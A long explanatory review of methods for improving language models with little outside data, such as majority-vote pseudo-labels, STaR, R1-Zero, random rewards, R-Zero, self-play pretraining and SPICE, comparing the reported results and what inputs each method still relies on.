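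Much of the benefit may have come from the loop's own checks. When Shi and colleagues removed the feedback on how many answers had passed, the scores of two models worsened by 14.3% on average, more than twice the effect of removing any other part. Replacing the supervisor with a 235-billion-parameter model lowered the 8B model's failure rate only from 7.9% to 7.8%. Shi and colleagues did not test a supervisor the same size as the student, which would show whether the supervisor needed to be stronger.

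The supervisor added between zero and about two minutes to each training step. It also occupied four of the eight GPUs in the server used for all but the largest model, so the added time understates the compute it required. Reviewing 30–40% of the material gave nearly the full benefit, so a version that uses less compute is possible.

An earlier copy of a model might help restore some of the abilities it lost in later training. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on company documents mixed with chat data, which cut its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original model raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents. The experiment didn't measure safety, but an earlier copy that still refuses harmful requests could in principle teach the newer model to refuse them again.

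### Who can use a stronger model

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities. Anyone can compute these for a model with downloadable weights, but a company that sells access to its model may provide only text. The method of Kou and colleagues works with text alone.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. American developers such as OpenAI have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, and the dispute continued in 2026. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but a developer who relies on the strongest models for feedback may lose access to them, and the developer of the strongest model has no stronger source of feedback.

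## Curated questions, with and without answers

A developer with no stronger model to learn from can still use questions that people have collected, such as school exercises and competition problems. Most of these come with answers, but the questions and answers are separate inputs, and several training methods use the questions and ignore the answers.

### Majority answers to existing questions

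Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, took only the questions from six existing datasets, which covered school mathematics (GSM8K), reading comprehension with numbers (DROP), multiple-choice science questions, and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. They had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, attempt each question 32 times, then fine-tuned it on all the attempts that ended in the majority answer.

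On GSM8K, single-attempt accuracy rose from 56.5% to 73.5%. Before training, PaLM needed a vote over many attempts to reach 74.4%, so most of the gain came from learning to give the vote-winning answer in one attempt. A vote by the trained model reached 82.1%, which suggests that it also learned something more. On the other five datasets, single-attempt accuracy improved by between 3.1 and 6.7 points.

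Wrong majority answers did limited damage because fewer attempts usually agreed on them, and each agreeing attempt adds one piece of reasoning to the training set. A question contributes 30 pieces if 30 of 32 attempts agree, but only eight if eight agree.

One experiment compared real questions with ones the model wrote itself. The researchers showed PaLM ten real GSM8K questions, had it write more in the same style, and kept those on which its answers mostly agreed. Training on these questions raised single-attempt accuracy to 66.2%, compared with 73.5% for the real ones. Both versions used pseudo-labels, so the 7.3-point difference came from the questions, though the two sets may also have differed in size. PaLM's prompt also included a few worked examples written by people.

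### Practising on the test

Test-time reinforcement learning also uses the majority answer as a pseudo-label, but takes a new vote as the model changes. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each question 64 times, then used 32 of the attempts for a GRPO update, with a reward of 1 for matching the majority answer. They trained on each benchmark's questions and measured accuracy on the same questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training. AMC is a mathematics competition that is easier than AIME.

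| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The trained models scored higher than the original models did by voting. On AMC, the average attempt by a trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored more than 20 points above the original model's voting score. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much as it did when trained with the real answers. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on others, so the model was not simply memorising its own answers.

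These gains are surprising on AIME, where only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers were right at the start of training. Zuo and colleagues attribute them to what they call a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 9 and eight attempts give 5, 5, 7, 3, 2, 9, 1 and 4. The vote wrongly picks 5, but the attempts that gave 7, 3, 2, 1 and 4 still correctly get zero reward. Because the model's wrong answers were scattered, 92% of the initial rewards were correct.

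This figure makes the method look better than it is. In the example, five of the eight rewards are correct, but GRPO gives the two wrong 5s an advantage of about +1.7 and the correct 9 an advantage of about −0.6. The update therefore favours a wrong answer over the right one, however many of the zero rewards are correct. The improvement has to come from questions where the vote is right, or from general habits that carry over between questions.

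There is good evidence that training changes a model's habits. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model initially scored 25.9% on the easiest of five difficulty levels and 36.3% on the middle one. A model that does worse on the easiest questions than on moderately hard ones is probably failing at something other than mathematics. Its attempts at the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those questions rose to 71.2%. Much of this gain probably came from learning to finish and state an answer clearly. He and colleagues likewise report that training on small question sets can improve reasoning even when the majority votes are incorrect, although long training runs on such votes eventually make models worse.

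Better habits of this kind don't explain all of the improvement. A Llama model already trained on the outputs of a strong reasoning model, and allowed much longer answers, still improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024.

The method can also make a model lose correct answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that on AMC, a small Qwen model sometimes got problems wrong that its first majority vote had answered correctly, and attributes this to repeated reinforcement of wrong majority answers.

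### What the questions decide

Even without answers, a set of questions settles the topic, the difficulty and the form of the answer.

The difficulty of the questions determines whether a vote carries any information. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain shrank from 45.4 points on the easiest level to 16.8 on the hardest. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that on one of the tasks that models almost always failed, TTRL moved Qwen2.5-7B from 1.5% to 1.8% and left Llama-3.1-8B at 0.8%. On tasks that suited them better, the same two models gained between 8.7 and 28.4 points. Choosing questions at a level the model can partly manage therefore gives it substantial outside help, even if the answers are discarded.

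The form of the answer matters because a vote needs answers that can match. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so attempts can be compared exactly, and wrong attempts can give many different answers. GPQA questions have four options, so wrong attempts are split among only three, and one of those can easily win the vote. This may be one reason that GPQA scores changed by only −1.4 to +4.9 points across the six models in the main experiment, though GPQA also tests scientific knowledge that a vote can't supply.

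### Training with an answer key

STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", is an early method that used the answers but needed very little human reasoning. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and gave it ten questions with worked reasoning as examples. Each round had four steps:

1. GPT-J wrote reasoning and an answer for each training question.
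2. The researchers kept the reasoning that reached the correct answer.
3. For the questions GPT-J had got wrong, they showed it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there.
4. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on everything that had reached the right answer, leaving out the hints, and used the result in the next round.

Without the third step, the model would learn only from its successes and never train on questions it always fails. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations with 9,741 training questions, STaR scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. Fine-tuning GPT-J to give the correct answers directly, with no reasoning, scored 60.0%. Training on its own reasoning, filtered by the answer key, therefore improved the model more than training on the answers alone.

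The filter compares only the final answer with the key, so bad reasoning that ends in a lucky guess passes. With five options, a guess is right about 20% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from an answer key became the standard way to train reasoning models after DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained one of the paper's models, R1-Zero, from a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on human solutions. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for placing its reasoning and answer between the right markers. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, its accuracy on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

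R1-Zero had no human reasoning to imitate during this training, but it had many questions. The paper lists 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, about 80,000 in total. The true number is uncertain, because the paper also says that training passed through the questions 1.6 times, which would imply about 208,000. The questions needed checkable answers, so DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is hard to determine.

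Even the reward for formatting may be unnecessary. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), a model received a reward of 1 for matching the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and it still learned the required format early in training.

### One question

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied training with far fewer than 80,000 questions with answers. They drew 1,209 questions at random from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 mathematics questions, according to *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one or two of the 1,209, copied to fill a batch of 128, with eight attempts at each copy. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

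| Questions used in training | MATH-500 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

The model solved the one question it was trained on almost every time within 100 steps, but its scores on other questions kept rising for more than a thousand steps after that. A model can't learn much mathematics from a single question, so the training must have brought out abilities it already had.

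Another effective question asks for the speed of the wind on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key has 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. A strict match would therefore have penalised the more accurate answer, yet training on this question worked well.

Wang and colleagues chose their best questions by first training on all 1,209 questions and their answers, then ranking the questions by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied. But this selection wasn't essential, because almost every question they tried raised the model's MATH-500 score by about 30 points or more. The two exceptions were questions on which the model rarely earned a reward.

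The researchers found that much of the gain from some questions, and from training on the full set, came from correcting the format of answers. They also ran a version that didn't reward correct answers and only encouraged the model to vary its wording. It gained 27.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 37.6 for the best single question, so the answer accounted for perhaps a quarter of the improvement on this model and benchmark.

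### Random and wrong rewards

Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key with rewards that were random, depended only on formatting or favoured incorrect answers. Qwen2.5-Math models still improved substantially, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse.

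Shao and colleagues trace the improvement from random rewards to the cap that GRPO places on each update. Without the cap, random rewards would have no average effect, because over many attempts they raise and lower each response equally often. Suppose the cap limits a change in a token's probability to 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 90% would be allowed to rise to 108%, so the cap never limits its rise, since a probability can't exceed 100%. A token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%. Random updates can therefore strengthen common habits more than rare ones. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of program code, and strengthening this habit apparently improves its answers. A model whose common habits are less useful would not improve.

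Another explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test questions. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this to contamination, meaning that the web text used in pretraining included benchmark questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that meaningless rewards then cause the model to retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

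*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested this with RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic problems that no model can have seen. On these problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The benefit of random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the release of Qwen2.5-Math. These results are strong evidence that old benchmarks make an answer key look less valuable than it is.

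Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that its training questions came from DeepScaleR, whose sources aren't among those listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But a model trained on clean questions can still recall the answers to contaminated test questions, which weakens this objection. The paper also argues that random rewards under the cap mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* summarises other work that finds the cap's bias too small to provide a learning signal and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, caps and models, so researchers haven't settled the cause.

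*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides evidence against a Qwen-only explanation. It started with an OLMo-2 checkpoint that scored 20.5% and trained it with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens instead of questions. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real questions rose to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens alone had a very different outcome. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. An instruction that names the subject and the form of the answer can therefore be a useful input even without a question.

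These findings also affect how much to trust TTRL and the one-question experiment. Both relied heavily on Qwen2.5 models and on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, all of which predate those models. A 37-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B may include a good deal of recall and formatting. The results for Llama are smaller but easier to believe. TTRL raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 by 15.1 points, and that model could hardly reconstruct the test. *Better, Faster* reports an average gain of 6.14% for Qwen2.5 models with majority-vote labels, so its comparison with true answers needs the same caution.

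### Giving a model the answer

An answer key normally tells a model only which attempts were right. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested what small models can do when they see the answer itself. They used eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and five sets of questions on mathematics, logic and sport. The experiment involved no training:

1. The model answered every question.
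2. For each mistake, it saw its own reasoning, its wrong answer and the correct answer. It then wrote a hint of one to three sentences that would have helped, without giving the answer away.
3. It tried the question again with the hint but without the correct answer.

With hints, accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points. As a baseline, the researchers told the models that their answer was wrong and asked for another. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.45 points across 31 of the 40 combinations of model and question set, so the hints themselves may have added only about two points. The baseline also benefits from the sports questions, which have two possible answers, so a model told that its first answer was wrong can simply switch.

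Many of the hints were too general or illogical. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and they were often repetitive or strayed from the problem. Successful and unsuccessful hints used much the same vocabulary, so a simple filter on wording would not separate them.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan conclude that a model that can't repair its reasoning when shown the answer is unlikely to do so without it. The test is somewhat harsher than that description, because the model must also condense what it has understood into a hint that doesn't reveal the answer. The average also includes questions the model got right the first time. A model that started at 80% and gained 4.4 points would have corrected about a fifth of its mistakes. Larger models may do much better.

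Still, the result fits what happened when Zelikman and colleagues gave GPT-J the correct answers to questions it had missed. An answer helps a model only if the model can produce reasoning that leads to it. On CommonsenseQA, these hints added usable reasoning for another 8.5% of the training questions. On GSM8K, where each problem takes two to eight steps of calculation, they added 0.5%, and the final score was 10.7% with hints and 10.1% without.

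## Systems that report improvement from almost no outside data

GPT-J practised on thousands of questions that people had written and answered. Some systems are designed to work without such a collection, and their creators describe them as improving from "zero data" or even "nothing". Most still rely on some outside input, which is usually easiest to find by asking who supplied the questions and who decided what counted as a good answer.

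### Starting from seeds and principles

Self-Instruct (2022) began with 175 tasks that people had written and answered. The researchers showed a model some of these tasks and had it write new ones in the same style, along with responses. They used simple rules to remove weak examples and fine-tuned a model on the rest, without judging whether the responses were good.

Dromedary (2023) added 16 written principles for the model to follow when it answered. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on those answers so that it would behave the same way without being shown the principles. Seed tasks mainly influence which questions a model practises on, while principles set a standard for its answers. Neither system repeated the cycle, and both used some human input.

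An experiment by Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, suggests that a small seed set can matter a lot. They had several models write 1,000 queries each and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of query a set contains. Without seeds, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and two other strong models scored lower. The 175 human-written Self-Instruct tasks scored 20.0, higher than any of these models' sets of 1,000.

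When the researchers drew on the whole seed pool to prompt a model, the variety score rose to 29.1. Other ways of using seeds helped less. The experiment didn't test whether the more varied queries were better for training.

### I-SHEEP: repeating the cycle

I-SHEEP turns this one-off procedure into a loop. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model sees a few seed tasks and a standard prompt from Alpaca, an earlier instruction-tuning project, and writes new tasks.
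2. It answers them without examples.
3. It scores each answer for quality and for how well it follows the instruction.
4. Simple rules and a minimum score of 8 remove the weaker examples.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on what remains, and the result writes the next round's data.

Each round starts with about 10,000 generated examples. Liang and colleagues tested the method on six Qwen-1.5 models. The table shows results on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, and TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

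| Model size | IFEval, round 1 | IFEval, best round | IFEval, next round | TriviaQA, before training | TriviaQA, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 15.5 | 16.3 (round 2) | 13.7 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| 4B | 19.4 | 19.8 (round 2) | 18.9 | 41.0 | 35.4 |
| 7B | 28.5 | 30.1 (round 2) | 29.2 | 51.0 | 40.5 |
| 14B | 28.8 | 30.9 (round 2) | 30.1 | 57.7 | 55.3 |
| 32B | 33.5 | 36.4 (round 3) | 33.8 | 65.9 | 59.0 |
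| 72B | 35.7 | 44.6 (round 5) | 42.3 | 58.1 | 70.0 |

Larger models kept improving for longer, but the gains in the smaller ones were tiny. The 4B model's gain of 0.37 points is about two of IFEval's 541 prompts. Only the 72B model's gain is large enough to be convincing evidence that repeating the cycle helps.

Even there, some of the benefit came from more data. The 72B model reached 41.2 in round 3, but training it once on 20,000 examples from the original model gave 39.4. Its self-assessment also helped, as the round 3 score was 37.5 without it.

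All the models up to 32B lost factual knowledge, or at least became worse at expressing it. The 72B model gained 12 points on TriviaQA, probably because it already knew many of the answers and learned to give them in the form the test expected. It had started below the 32B model, which is odd for a model more than twice the size, and training it on unfiltered data, as in Self-Instruct, gave an even higher score of 71.3.

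The 72B model's score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, also fell from 7.97 to 5.45 in the fourth round. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, in which every conversation had only one turn. The model's own scores couldn't show this problem because the model scored only the kind of data it generated.

Once started, the loop runs without another model, an outside tool or new human input. But people supplied the seeds, the prompt, the scoring criteria and the filtering rules, so Liang and colleagues overstate the case when they call the task "continuous self-alignment with nothing".

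### Crescent: removing the seeds

In *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that existing methods often depend on seed data or a third-party model. Their system, Crescent, uses neither. It uses a "bait prompt" to get the model to produce raw mathematics questions, then removes repetition by rejection sampling, discarding candidates too similar to others. It takes the majority vote among the model's own answers as the pseudo-label for each question.

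The Crescent paper reports that fine-tuning on Crescent's questions and answers improved the model's mathematical reasoning while preserving its general performance. The same data was also more effective for training weaker models than data produced by expanding a seed set. For those weaker models, Crescent's output is an external signal because a stronger model wrote it.

The claim to need no seeds or outside models is sound, and "zero external supervision signals" is fair if supervision means examples or labels. But people still choose the subject and write the prompt, and the random-token experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* showed that such choices can matter a great deal.

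### Self-Questioning Language Models: naming the topic

In Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the proposer also learns from experience. The only stated input is a prompt that names a topic. One network plays both proposer and solver, and the solver attempts each question four times. The method has two versions:

- **Mathematics:** the solver learns from a majority vote. The proposer earns 1 if two or three of the four answers agree, and 0 if all four agree or all four differ.
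- **Programming:** the proposer writes five tests with each problem. The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes, and the proposer earns 1 if the program passes some but not all of them.

In the mathematics version, the proposer doesn't supply an answer, because there would be no reason to trust it more than the solver's. The programming version runs programs against tests, but the model writes those tests, so a wrong test can still reward a wrong program.

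The table shows accuracy in per cent for 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. In the fourth column, the solver earned reward only for formatting its answer correctly.

| Test | Before | Self-play | Format reward only | Proposer never updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 93.4 |
| Linear equations | 44.0 | 60.0 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| Programming | 32.0 | 39.1 | Not tested | 34.3 |

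The multiplication result is the strongest, since learning the format accounts for only 3.5 points of the 15.7-point gain, compared with 11.3 of 16 for linear equations. Updating the proposer made little difference in multiplication and seems to have helped most in programming, though the programming test had only 123 problems.

One of the paper's examples shows how a vote can go wrong. After 20 steps, the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver rounded 3.69 down to 3 and answered 235, but the correct value is about 235.69. If most attempts rounded the same way, training would reward the wrong answer.

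The system also uses more outside input than a topic. Chen and colleagues chose an instruction-tuned model partly because the proposer needs to follow instructions, and they revised the prompts by hand. The final algebra prompt specifies word problems with linear equations in up to two variables, which closely matches the test. They also report the best test accuracy reached in 100 training steps, so they effectively used labelled test questions to choose the stopping point. The method needs no example questions or outside answers, but people still decide quite precisely what the model should practise.

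### R-Zero: learning to ask questions at the right level

R-Zero gives the two roles to separate copies of one pretrained model. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, call them the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is:

reward = max(0, 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5| − repetition penalty)

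A question scores 1 if five of ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree and 0 if all ten agree. It then incurs a penalty equal to the share of the batch made up of similarly worded questions, so if near-copies make up a tenth of the batch, each loses 0.1. A question in the wrong format scores 0.

After training, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. A filter keeps those on which three to seven answers agree, and the Solver trains on them with the majority answer as the pseudo-label. The two models take turns training.

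The table shows the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds. In the middle column, the Solver trained on questions from an untrained Challenger.

| Starting model | Before | Untrained Challenger | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 |

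Training the Challenger helped every model. The gains were smaller for the OctoThinker models, which come from the Llama family. The smaller Qwen model improved the most overall, but its score on the AIME 2025 competition fell from 10.3 to 9.6.

Huang and colleagues report gains of 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning for Qwen3-4B, but the paper's main tables imply gains of 7.36 and 4.81. The project page for *R-Zero* shows that the 7.54 is the gain in an overall average that includes mathematics, and that it uses a much lower starting score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test (37.38 instead of 50.58). The improvement looks real, but its size depends heavily on how the starting model was tested.

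Most of the improvement came in the first round. These are the average mathematics scores for three sizes of Qwen3:

| Model size | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7B | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4B | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

All three models stayed above their starting scores, but none improved for four rounds in a row. The decline continued in the 15-round run by Wang and colleagues. The main results for R-Zero stop after round 3, just before the 4B model declines.

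A likely reason for the decline is that the majority answers become less accurate. VentureBeat reports that, judged against a much stronger model, 79% of these pseudo-labels were right in the first round and 63% by the third. The Challenger gets a higher reward for questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, and majority votes are less reliable on those questions. By the third round, the Solver was being rewarded for a wrong answer on more than a third of the training questions. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the 4B model still improved slightly in that round.

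The task filter is meant to limit this problem by removing questions with very little agreement, which are often ambiguous. Without it, the 4B model's mathematics average fell from 49.07 to 47.35 and its general average from 31.15 to 26.69. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics average further, to 45.76. The loop therefore depends on rules that people designed.

Later systems change different parts of the design. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the Solver disagree, and *J-Zero* adds a judge. R-Few, from *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), brings back a small amount of human input.

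R-Zero has a strong claim to being independent of outside signals after pretraining, because its training uses no seed questions, answer key, program execution or stronger judge. But people still chose mathematics as the subject, where answers are easy to compare and vote on, and the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining.

### Self-play without pretraining

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removes the pretrained model too. It starts with two small networks with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation. Running a program produces a sequence of bytes, the units in which computers store text, images and sound. The learner practises predicting each next byte.

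The generator can't simply earn rewards for sequences that are hard to predict, because random noise is hard to predict and teaches nothing. Its reward instead measures whether a new sequence would push the learner's weights along the same line as its recent learning:

reward = |direction of learning from the new sequence · recent change in the learner's weights|

The dot stands for a weighted inner product, which is large when the two directions line up. A sequence the learner has mastered would hardly change its weights, so it scores low. Noise also scores low, because the weight changes it causes don't line up with earlier progress.

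The results are impressive for a system that has never trained on natural data. Its predictions of text, images, speech, music and computer code improved steadily with more computation, following a power law:

loss = E + A × computation^(−α)

Here E is the loss that more computation can't remove, and α describes how fast the loss approaches E. For web text, α was 0.123, compared with 0.048–0.099 in earlier studies of models trained on ordinary data. For C code it was 0.116, compared with 0.17.

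A similar α doesn't mean similar ability, because the floor can be much higher. Cowsik and colleagues explain this by distinguishing patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as copying and repetition, from information that depends on the particular world the data came from, such as the spelling of a word or the date of a battle. Self-play can teach a model the general patterns, but the model needs outside data to learn the rest.

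The self-play models still predict text much worse than models pretrained on ordinary text. A version with one million parameters needed 5.34 bits per byte to predict web text, equivalent to choosing among about 40 equally likely bytes. Guessing evenly among all 256 bytes takes 8 bits, while large language models trained on ordinary text need roughly 1. The largest self-play models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and nobody has shown that the trend continues at the scale of a useful language model.

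The generator did find useful structure. By round 512, it had written programs that produced Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers drew 164 million random programs and found none that produced these sequences. The learner could also learn simple rules from examples, such as reversing a string.

It is less clear how much the reward contributed. In the one-million-parameter test, random programs gave a text loss of 7.75 bits, compared with 5.34 for the full method. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among programs, the loss was 5.96, so about three-quarters of the benefit remained. Part of that benefit may have come from how the system replays and edits earlier programs, which deliberately preserves different lengths and structures.

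Self-play can also shorten ordinary training. A model that started from the self-play weights finished training on a set of audio recordings after 320 million tokens instead of 496 million, though its advantage in accuracy had mostly disappeared by then. These figures exclude self-play itself, which had a budget of 34 billion tokens, nearly 200 times the number saved. That much extra training would be worthwhile only if many later models could reuse the weights.

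No natural data updated the weights, so this system best fits the term "zero data". The researchers did use web text and DNA sequences to choose settings such as the learning rate, which they acknowledge as limited leakage. They also added ten shortcut instructions based on common patterns in programs written by people. The loop isn't closed either, because the machine that runs the programs determines every sequence the learner receives.

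### What "zero data" means

The word "zero" has changed meaning as researchers have removed more inputs. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, it meant only that the model had no worked solutions to imitate before reinforcement learning. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), it also meant that the model wrote its own tasks.

Other papers use the term even though their systems rely on tools. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models to understand images without using any existing pictures. One copy of the model describes a scene, another writes code that draws it, and a third answers questions about the result, so the images come from the software that runs the code. *Agent0* also claims to use no external data, though its training includes tools. *Dr. Zero* goes further, since it trains "without training data" but can search all of English Wikipedia.

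"Without external supervision" can also mean different things. In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model score its own answers and learn from the scores. This raised accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 31.23% to 37.09%. The questions came from an existing dataset, so the phrase here means only that the model received no outside answers or judgements.

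| System | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Worked solutions | Questions and an answer key |
| Reinforcement Learning Contemplation | Answers and outside judges | Supplied questions |
| Dr. Zero | Questions and answers written by people | Wikipedia and a search engine |
| MM-Zero | Supplied images and questions | Software that runs the drawing code |
| R-Zero | Questions, answers and tools | A pretrained model and a chosen subject |
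| Self-play pretraining | Natural data in every weight update | A program interpreter and natural data for choosing settings |

The papers generally describe their inputs, so none of these uses of "zero-data" is dishonest, but the shared label makes very different results look comparable. Unlike R-Zero, a system that can search an encyclopaedia can learn facts that were never in its weights. The label is therefore informative only when it comes with a list of what the system still uses.

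### Does pretraining count?

The best defence of the zero-data label is that it describes what a developer needs to improve a model that is already pretrained, and R-Zero needs no new questions or answers. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, define the zero-data approach as starting from "nothing but a base model". Similarly, *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* claims improvement without *additional* data. Also, in a fair comparison, a model trained on human questions would usually start from the same weights, so pretraining would affect both models.

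This is a good argument about cost. If two methods start from the same model and reach the same score, the one that needs no new data is cheaper, and there is no reason to count the cost of pretraining against it again.

The argument is much weaker as a claim about where the ability came from. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that strong reasoning is already latent in pretrained weights and that a few examples can bring it out, so pretraining is the bottleneck. The R-Zero results fit this view, since the same procedure added 7.4 points to Qwen3-4B but only 2.7 to OctoThinker-3B. The difference suggests that pretraining affects how much a model gains afterwards, so it can't be treated as just a fixed input.

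I-SHEEP and R-Zero both stopped improving after a few rounds, though larger models generally kept improving for longer. If further gains require starting again with a better pretrained model, outside data still enters the process, but less often and in much larger amounts.

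## Side-by-side comparisons of the signals

R-Zero helped some starting models much more than others, so results from separate papers can't show which outside signal helps most. In late 2025, two groups compared several signals on the same models and tests. One built SPICE, which draws its tasks from documents, and the other built R-Few, which adds a small set of questions with answers. In 2026, two other teams reran SPICE and usually found a smaller lead over R-Zero than the SPICE paper had reported.

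### Questions about a hidden document

SPICE (Self-Play In Corpus Environments) uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads one of 20,000 documents, half of them about mathematics, and writes a question and its answer. The solver attempts the question eight times without seeing the document. Each attempt earns 1 if it matches the proposer's answer and 0 if it doesn't.

As in SCOPE, hiding the document makes the judgement in SPICE partly independent of the solver. Unlike R-Zero's majority vote, SPICE's answer key can be right even when every attempt is wrong, though its accuracy depends on how well the proposer reads the document.

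One of the documents gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the document states. Much later, it generated a question from the same document about a fictional planet. The planet's moon is as wide as ours and orbits at 374,000 km, its star is as wide as the Sun, and the question is how far away the star must be for perfect eclipses. The answer, about 149.6 million km, is the Earth–Sun distance in the document, but the solver had to calculate it from a ratio.

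The proposer's reward depends on p, the share of attempts that are correct:

variance = p × (1 − p)  
reward = e^(−(variance − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

| Correct attempts out of eight | Variance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 6 (or 2) | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| 7 (or 1) | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 8 (or 0) | 0 | 0.04 |

The proposer loses 0.1 for an invalid question. R-Zero's reward also peaks when half the attempts match, but it falls linearly on either side, so a question with six matching attempts out of eight would earn 0.5 before any repetition penalty. SPICE reduces the reward less for questions that are slightly too easy or too hard.

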